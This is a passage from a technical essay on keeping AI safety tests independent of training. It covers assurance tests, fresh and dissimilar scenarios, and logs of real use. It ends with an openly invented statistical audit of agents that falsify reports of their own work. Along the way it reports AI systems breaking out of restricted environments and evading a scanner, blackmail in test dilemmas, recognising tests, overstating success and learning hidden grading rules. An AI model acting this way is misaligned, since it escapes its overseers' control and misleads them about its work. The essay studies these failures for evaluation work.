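A company can also hide a test from its own engineers. Google described doing this in its report on the first Gemini systems, part of which appears in HackerNoon's *Gemini a Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models Responsible Deployment*. Besides the tests used in development, a group outside the development team ran "assurance" tests at the end of major stages of training. The test data were "strictly held-out", and only high-level insights went back into training.

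This costs less than outside testing and does not require the company to expose its system. It keeps the test items out of training, but the developer can still choose among versions by score to a limited extent. A team can be guided by a high-level insight such as "the new version is worse on child safety" if it gets one after every version. Under Dwork and colleagues' bound, a held-out set's guarantee soon stops holding even if the set is used only to give yes-or-no answers. The testers also work for a company that wants to release the product.

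Google's recent documents give less detail about this separation. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for an image generator released in May 2025, still distinguishes development tests from assurance tests, which specialised teams built and ran independently. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists development tests, automated attacks, reviews before release, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) by specialists outside the development team, but it mentions neither assurance tests nor held-out prompts. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card (May 2026) describes the same arrangement for red teaming. Google's guidance for outside developers does connect held-out data with assurance tests, and Google may well keep such data for its own systems too, but outsiders cannot credit it for a precaution it does not document.

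The Gemini 3 Pro card reports a 10.4% improvement in text safety over Gemini 2.5 Pro. An ecologist would call this a calibration result, because it comes from automated development-phase tests, which Google runs throughout training to monitor progress. The red teaming was more independent, but for content safety the card reports only that performance was similar or better.

Other developers' documents can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has headings for "challenging prompts" and for conversations with simulated adversarial users. These headings indicate how demanding the tests are, but readers also need to know whether the training team saw the prompts or the scores.

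### Tests written after training ended

A test written after training has finished cannot influence that training. Some coding benchmarks therefore record when each problem first appeared. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, gives a score for problems from January to May 2025 only. For a safety test, the tester would write the scenarios only after the developer had fixed the final version of the system and handed over a digital fingerprint of it. The developer could still have trained on cases that resemble last year's test, though, and new scenarios in an old format are as easy to recognise as the old ones.

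The tester also needs to know when training ended. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff", the point at which a system's general information ends, but fine-tuning can continue long afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025 and came out that November, so a test published in May 2025 might have influenced it. A system can also have more than one cutoff. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, the system's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some subjects but may stop at January 2025 in others.

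Relying on new tests takes a lot of work because each one is fully independent only for systems that already exist. Google's index dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. A tester who wanted new scenarios for each would have had about three weeks to write them, check the grading and run the test. New tests also make it harder to compare results over time, and Google warns in its cards that scores on updated prompts are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The tester can partly solve this by also running the previous system on the new test.

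### Tests unlike the training cases

Keeping scenarios secret and checking their dates does little to rule out imitation of the training cases, so the tester also needs scenarios that differ from them. The tester can list the features of the training cases, such as the temptation, the system's role, its tools, the subject and the form of the prompt, and then write scenarios that share as few of them as possible. Such a test directly measures whether the trained behaviour carries over to new situations. The general audit in *Teaching Claude Why* did this, and it exposed a weakness that the blackmail dilemmas could no longer reveal.

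To keep a test separate from training, the tester has to know what the training cases were. Outside bodies rarely know this, although a developer could give them a confidential list of categories without sharing the data. Even an honest developer's list may be wrong. For example, Google did not intend its penalty for shortcuts to affect written reasoning, so a list based on its plans would have left out written reasoning.

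The tester also has to decide how different the scenarios should be from the training cases, since very strange scenarios would reveal little about ordinary use. Following the matched splits that Linnenbrink and colleagues designed for maps, the tester could measure how far a sample of real requests lies from the nearest training cases, then choose scenarios at similar distances. However, the distance measure may miss differences that affect the model's answers. In one experiment on conditional misalignment, changing a road trip to a fishing trip in the prompt was enough to bring out misaligned answers, although most measures of text similarity would rate the two prompts as very similar.

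### Records of behaviour in real use

An ecologist who doubts a model can test it on data from the next field season. The nearest equivalent for AI is a random sample of what a system did for its users after release. This largely avoids the problem of a system recognising that it is being tested, because the sample comes from real use. It also removes the need to guess which situations matter, at least for current users.

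In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that a new system had broken out of restricted environments and evaded a scanner while the company was using it internally. Earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour. Some of the system's actions looked harmless individually and suspicious only as a sequence, so a useful record has to include whole tasks, not just single replies.

Detecting rare behaviour requires very large samples. If something happens in one conversation in 10,000, an analyst needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Grading errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. In a sample of 100,000, an AI judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations would raise about 500 false alarms alongside ten real cases, and people would have to read them all. Some deception leaves no trace in the conversation. For example, a grader may be unable to tell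 whether the system ran the checks it reported. Reading users' conversations also intrudes on their privacy.

The evidence comes after any harm has happened, although releasing to a small group limits the harm. It also stops being independent once engineers train the next version on the failures they found, so testing that version requires new records.

### A comparison system trained without the suspect data

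The remedies described so far try to keep the test independent. A developer can instead measure how much the suspect training affected the test results, by training two copies of a system in the same way, except that one never sees the test-like cases. The developer then runs both copies on the test and in situations unlike it. The differences between the copies show how much the training improved behaviour in each setting, which is enough to estimate carry-over. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments worked this way, as did Google's second run, in which the grader could not see the written reasoning.

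Training a leading system twice would be extremely expensive. Starting both copies from a late stage of training would cost less, but any descriptions of the test in the earlier training text would then affect both copies equally, so comparing them wouldn't reveal that effect. Training small systems would cost even less, but they may not respond to training as large ones do. The developer would also need several pairs of copies, because two training runs can differ by chance.

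The comparison also needs many test items. The carry-over of 0.26 calculated earlier was based on a fall from 22% to 16.5% outside the test. With 300 independent items for each copy, its 95% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.56, which is too wide to be of much use. With 3,000 items, it would run from about 0.17 to 0.36. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer trains the second copy for them.

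### A test of equations that needs no held-out data

Because it is so hard to keep held-out data independent, a test that does not require setting data aside would be valuable. Song and Levine offer one for ecological models. They check whether the observations satisfy a relation that must hold if the equations are right, whatever values the parameters have.

Take the lynx. Their population v changes at a rate dv/dt = G − L, where G is the rate of gain from births and L the rate of loss from deaths. If the population fluctuates without growing for ever or dying out, its average rate of change over a long period is zero. Gains and losses then have the same average, which angle brackets denote:

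⟨G⟩ = ⟨L⟩

The average rate of change of v² is also zero. That rate is 2v(G − L), so:

⟨vG⟩ = ⟨vL⟩

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. These two results therefore give Cov(G, v) = Cov(L, v), and dividing each side by its averages gives the relation that Song and Levine test:

Cov(G, v) / (⟨G⟩⟨v⟩) = Cov(L, v) / (⟨L⟩⟨v⟩)

(This short derivation ignores random noise. Their method tolerates a moderate amount.)

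In the Lotka-Volterra equations, the gain is δuv, where u is the number of hares, and the loss is γv. On the left, δ multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. On the right, γ cancels in the same way. What remains is:

Cov(uv, v) / (⟨uv⟩⟨v⟩) = Cov(v, v) / ⟨v⟩²

Both sides now contain only observed numbers, so the modeller has no parameters to fit and doesn't need to hold out data to check the fit. If trappers caught a constant share of each species, that share would cancel too, and pelt counts would work as well as a census.

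Song and Levine tested the relation on part of a laboratory record of tiny aquatic animals that eat green algae. Both sides of the relation came to 0.234. To allow for chance, they repeatedly resampled the data and calculated how many standard deviations separated the two sides. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, and they reject a model only above 1.96. Across ten repetitions of the experiment, the difference averaged 0.51 for the Lotka-Volterra predator equation and 6.53 for a rival model in which feeding depends on the ratio of predators to prey.

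On the full hare and lynx record, the result was 1.7 for the lynx and 4.9 for the hares. This supports the explanation that the equations fail for the hares but may be a useful approximation for the lynx. It doesn't prove it, partly because resampling single years ignores the similarity between neighbouring years, so the margin of error may be wrong.

Song and Levine warn that the test is more likely to pass a wrong model than to fail a right one. For example, if the number of prey never changed, uv would be proportional to v, and the two sides of the relation would match no matter what controlled the predators. The method also assumes that the species' own dynamics drive the fluctuations and that random disturbances do not dominate them. Passing the test does not produce a forecast of next year's lynx population. A modeller who uses the relation to choose among 40 equations still needs fresh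 data to test the chosen one.

### A comparable relation for AI systems

For AI, the nearest counterpart is probably a requirement that irrelevant changes leave behaviour the same. If a system avoids blackmail because blackmail harms people, it should do so equally often when the engineer has a different name or the emails arrive in another order. As with δ and γ, the analyst does not need to know the underlying rate, only that it is the same in both versions.

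Suppose an analyst writes 500 scenarios, each in two wordings. The system misbehaves only in the first wording for 30 scenarios and only in the second for 10. If wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The analyst can therefore reject the claim that wording makes no difference, without holding out any data. Claude Sonnet 4 has already failed a test of this kind, in the dilemma where the AI had another name.

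Song and Levine's relation follows mathematically from the equations, but deciding which changes are irrelevant to an AI system is a judgement that people can dispute. A system that misbehaves every time would also pass a check for equal behaviour across those changes, as would one that never misbehaves in anything resembling a test, so it is still necessary to measure how often misbehaviour occurs.

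A developer could also reward a system for giving the same response to scenarios that differ only in wording. That consistency would then be another product of fitting. Some of this training would be useful, since users benefit when a system's behaviour doesn't depend on accidents of phrasing. But the system could become consistent across the kinds of change used in training and remain sensitive to others. To check for that, the tester would have to keep some kinds of change secret, which brings back the original problem of keeping the test out of training.

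### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping a test secret prevents the developer from training on it but also makes its mistakes harder to find. If a system is judged to deceive users 4% of the time on a hidden test, readers cannot tell whether the scenarios were realistic or whether the judge was competent. The double-blind pilot makes this worse for the developer, who cannot read the responses and so cannot challenge a grade or investigate a real failure.

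Developers can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the lawmakers objected that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". Google had also refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. The company then told Fortune that the institute and other outside testers had checked the model. Protecting a test does not justify that refusal, because naming the testers would not have revealed any prompts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives independent outside testing more space, with separate sections for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

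ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by an international network of public AI institutes, recommends giving readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The tester can do much of this while keeping the test secret, by publishing who ran it, which version of the system they tested, how many scenarios they used, what kinds of behaviour these covered, how the judge compared with human graders, and what the developer learned and when. If the tester also published a digital fingerprint of the scenarios before the test, an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

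The best compromise is probably to publish a small random sample of the scenarios after each test and never use those again. If a tenth of 300 scenarios are faulty, a random 30 will include at least one faulty one about 96% of the time. The sample has to be random because a tester who picks the examples will tend to pick good ones. Each published scenario also shows developers what the rest look like, so the tester has to change the format from time to time as well as replace the published ones. A second outside body could inspect the full set in confidence, which would reveal less to developers, but the public would then have to trust two organisations instead of one.

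## A worked audit with numbers

Even when a test is kept secret, an auditor still has to work out which claims the results support. The following example is invented, as are all its numbers except those with a named source. An analyst has built a behaviour model that predicts how often AI agents falsify reports on their own work, and a regulator wants to use its forecasts. A developer also announces that its new system has almost stopped falsifying reports. The auditor checks both the model's forecasts and the developer's claim.

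The auditor first needs a definition of falsification. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) has a usable one. An agent's report is false if it claims success on a task that re-grading shows the agent failed, or if the saved output contradicts a specific claim about it. A report can meet this definition without the agent knowing it was false. The definition covers the most common problem, since *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classes 69% of 339 unfaithful claims as overstated success. A wider definition would give different rates. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also counts reports that don't mention a gap in the work, so it would include an agent that skipped a file without reporting it, which the definition used here would not.

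### The analyst's fit

The analyst used 12 AI systems, three from each of four developers, and scenarios from six generators. Each system ran 300 scenarios from each generator, giving 72 measured rates. The behaviour model predicts these rates from the system's general ability and a few features of the scenarios, such as whether the user mentions a deadline. The baseline forecast is the average rate in the fitting data.

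| Data used for scoring | Mean absolute error, in points | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted data | 1.5 | not a test |
| Random split of the 72 rates | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Whole generators held out | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| Whole developers held out | 6.5 | −0.08 |
| Baseline forecast | 6.0 | 0 |

The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the behaviour model removes, so for held-out generators it is 1 − 4.0/6.0 = 0.33. (A real audit would recalculate the baseline for each split. Here it is 6.0 throughout.)

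The result for the random split is close to the best possible. A rate of 10% measured on 300 independent scenarios has a standard error of 1.7 points, so even someone who knew every true rate would miss the measured ones by about 1.4 points on average. But under a random split, the fitting data include other rates for the same system and the same generator. The score of 0.67 therefore applies only to predicting missing entries in the analyst's own table.

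The negative score for held-out developers is harder to interpret because there are only four such developers. Suppose the behaviour model's errors for the four are 3, 5, 7 and 11 points, and the baseline's are 5, 6, 6 and 7. The behaviour model does better on two developers and worse on two. On average it is 0.5 points worse, with a 95% interval from 3.7 points better to 4.7 points worse. The auditor can conclude that the analyst has not shown skill on new developers, but not that the behaviour model is worse than the baseline.

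Even beating the baseline on every new generator would have been weak evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compares four newer AI systems with their predecessors on a measure of honesty, and all four newer ones score higher. The two-sided p-value is still 0.125, the lowest possible with four pairs, because two of the 16 possible patterns of wins and losses are this one-sided. With six generators, the p-value can be as low as 0.03, so the analyst could at least establish skill on new generators by beating the baseline on all six.

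The analyst may therefore claim that the behaviour model predicts how these 12 systems will behave on a new generator's scenarios, with about a third less error than the baseline. No split tested how well the model predicts the behaviour of the next release from one of the four developers, which is probably the forecast the regulator most wants. That test would need a split by release period.

A practical way to forecast results for a new developer's system is to run some of the scenarios on it first, then predict the rest. The best method in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* used results on a tenth of the questions to predict the full benchmark scores of unfamiliar model families, with an average error of 1.5 points. Those benchmarks measure ability, however, and falsification may be less regular.

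### The developer's fit

The developer's claim rests on a public test, which anyone can read. An outside body wrote a private test to the same specification and has never shown it to the developer. The older system and its successor each ran once on each of the same 300 public and 300 private scenarios.

| AI system | Falsified reports, public test | Falsified reports, private test |
|---|---|---|
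| Older system | 30 (10%) | 33 (11%) |
| Successor | 6 (2%) | 27 (9%) |
| Improvement | 8 points | 2 points |

The auditor compares the two improvements, not just the successor's two rates, because the private scenarios might be harder for every system. Subtracting the older system's rates removes any difficulty that affects both systems equally. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) makes no such comparison. It measures how much better coding agents do on visible tests of single features than on hidden tests that combine those features, and treats the whole gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. It does so because the specification requires everything in the hidden tests and a reference program passes them all. But combining features is also harder, and greater difficulty would also produce the larger gaps found for weaker systems.

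The public improvement has a 95% interval of 4.3 to 11.7 points, and the private one an interval of −2.8 to 6.8. These intervals don't show that the system improved on the public test and not on the private one, even though only the first excludes zero. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. If one experiment finds an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10, only the first is significant. But the difference of 15 has a standard error of 14, so it could easily be chance.

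The auditor therefore has to test the difference between the improvements:

(10 − 2) − (11 − 9) = 6 points

A rate p measured on n independent scenarios has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four rates add up:

standard error = √[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.11 × 0.89 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 300] = 0.031, or 3.1 points

The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 3.1, or −0.1 to 12.1 points, which just includes zero. With 1,200 scenarios in each cell and the same rates, the standard error would halve and the interval would be about 3 to 9.

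The smaller test was never likely to settle the question. If the true gap is 6 points, a test with 300 scenarios per cell will produce an interval that excludes zero only about half the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the size of a test. Applied to the four rates here, it gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.289 / 0.06² ≈ 630

The 0.289 is the sum of the four p(1 − p) terms, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. So the auditor needed about 630 independent scenarios per cell.

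### Paired and related scenarios

The calculation so far ignores that both systems ran the same scenarios. Miller recommends comparing them scenario by scenario, because two systems tend to fail on the same ones and this comparison removes the variation due to shared difficulty. Suppose that on the public test, only the older system falsified its report in 26 scenarios, and only the successor did so in 2. On the private test, the counts are 21 and 15. The standard error falls to 2.6 points, and the interval becomes 0.9 to 11.1, which excludes zero.

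Stopping there would overstate the evidence. Each test has 25 templates with 12 related scenarios each, which provide less information than 300 independent scenarios. If the differences between the two systems correlate at 0.1 within a template, the variance is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as large as under independence, and the interval includes zero again.

| Method | 300 scenarios per cell | 1,200 scenarios per cell |
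|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, independent scenarios | −0.1 to 12.1 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Paired, independent scenarios | 0.9 to 11.1 | 3.4 to 8.6 |
| Paired, 12 scenarios per template | −1.5 to 13.5 | 2.3 to 9.7 |
| Paired, 48 scenarios per template | – | −0.1 to 12.1 |

In the bottom row, the auditor reaches 1,200 scenarios by writing more from the same 25 templates, and the interval is no better than the original. Writing 75 new templates would be more work, but it is the only way to get most of the benefit.

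The real correlation may be higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and answers to questions about the same rule correlate at about 0.9. Its thousands of questions therefore contain as much information as about 130 independent ones, and allowing for this widens a typical interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. That correlation is between scores, though, and the correlation between differences in two systems' scores can be much lower if both systems find the same templates hard. In Miller's figures for three real benchmarks, standard errors grow by a factor of 1.1 on one and 3 on another.

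The choice of groups also matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a large benchmark cannot separate any of nine pairs of closely ranked systems when its questions are grouped by difficulty. The auditor should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, then estimate the correlation from the data. A simple method is to resample whole templates, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with their paraphrases. With only 25 templates, the estimate will still be rough.

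An auditor who checks many systems can also find differences that look significant only by chance. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compares the effects of eight techniques on public and private data for six AI systems, a total of 48 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of these would look significant by chance, so the study applies a stricter one. One technique raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on private data and 1.0 on public data, but the difference was significant at the stricter threshold for only two of the six systems.

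### Other causes of the gap

If a larger test confirms the gap, training on the public scenarios or on imitations of them is an obvious explanation, but not the only one.

When the starting rates differ, the choice of scale can create a gap between the two improvements. If the older system had falsified 30% of its private reports and the successor 14%, the private improvement would be larger in percentage points (16 against 8) but smaller as a proportion (53% against 80%). In economics, where researchers often compare changes in two groups, Roth and Sant'Anna's *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the assumption of equal underlying change holds on every scale only under a stricter condition. Here the starting rates are 10% and 11%, so scale hardly matters. The private rate would have fallen to 3% with an equal improvement in percentage points, or 2.2%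 with an equal proportional improvement, but the measured rate is 9%.

Luck could explain part of the gap if the developer used the public test to choose among versions. If ten equally good versions each had a true rate of 3.5%, the lowest of their ten measured rates would be about 2% on average. That would account for roughly 1.5 points of the 6-point gap.

The private scenarios may also be harder in a way that affects only the successor, or contain temptations that the developer's repair did not address. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. All nine AI systems it tests score 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted after a cutoff date than on those from 2020 or earlier. The weaker systems may have trained on the old puzzles, or the new ones may be harder for them, and 56 new puzzles are too few to tell which. *ConStat* (2024) accounts for difficulty by comparing a system with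 a set of reference systems. The auditor could do this with other developers' recent releases, but only if those developers had not also trained for the public test.

Two new sets of scenarios would do more to separate the explanations. One keeps the public test's format but uses new templates. The other keeps the public test's temptations but presents them in a form the developer has never seen, for example as a long work log instead of a short brief. The successor's expected rates are roughly as follows:

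| Explanation | Familiar format, new templates | Familiar temptations, new format |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with no real gap | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Training on the public scenarios themselves | 9% | 9% |
| Training on imitations of the format, or recognising it as a test | 2% | 9% |
| A real repair, but only for the public test's temptations | 2% | 2% |

Three hundred independent scenarios in each set would be enough to distinguish 2% from 9%. If several causes acted together, the rates would fall in between, and the auditor might not be able to tell the causes apart.

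Rewriting itself could make scenarios harder, so the auditor should rewrite the private ones too and check that the successor's rate on them stays near 9%. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses controls of this kind. A program generated new versions of mathematics problems with different numbers, names and wording. Average accuracy across 16 AI systems fell from 84% to 70% on a well-known 2024 competition. It hardly changed on an easy, widely circulated set or on a hard set that few people had used, so the rewriting alone probably did not cause the fall.

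If a system stated details it was never given, that would be more direct evidence that it was trained on the public scenarios. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes asking AI systems to list their instructions for a task, then looking for rules that appear only in the hidden grading tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and the earlier Kimi K3 on six. In a task about harmonising a tune, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the permitted range of all four voices, although the instructions didn't mention any ranges. The auditor could use the same method to check whether a system lists the public test's grading rules.

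### The signed statement

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a safety evaluation should state the strongest claim its design supports, with exact counts and the unit they refer to. One of her examples is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gives harmful results for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is what users would encounter. In the invented case each system ran each scenario once, so the two rates are the same. With the results available so far, the auditor could sign this:

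> The behaviour model predicts how often these 12 AI systems falsify reports in scenarios from a new generator, with about one-third less error than using the average rate. It has no demonstrated skill for new developers, and nobody has tested it on later releases from the same four developers. The successor falsified its report in 6 of 300 public scenarios and 27 of 300 private ones, compared with 30 and 33 for the older system. The improvement was 6 percentage points larger on the public test (95% interval −1.5 to 13.5, assuming a correlation of 0.1 within templates). This result does not establish that the public test exaggerates the improvement, or show why if it does. Until further tests are complete, nobody should use the public rate of 2% to estimate how often the successor falsifies reports elsewhere.
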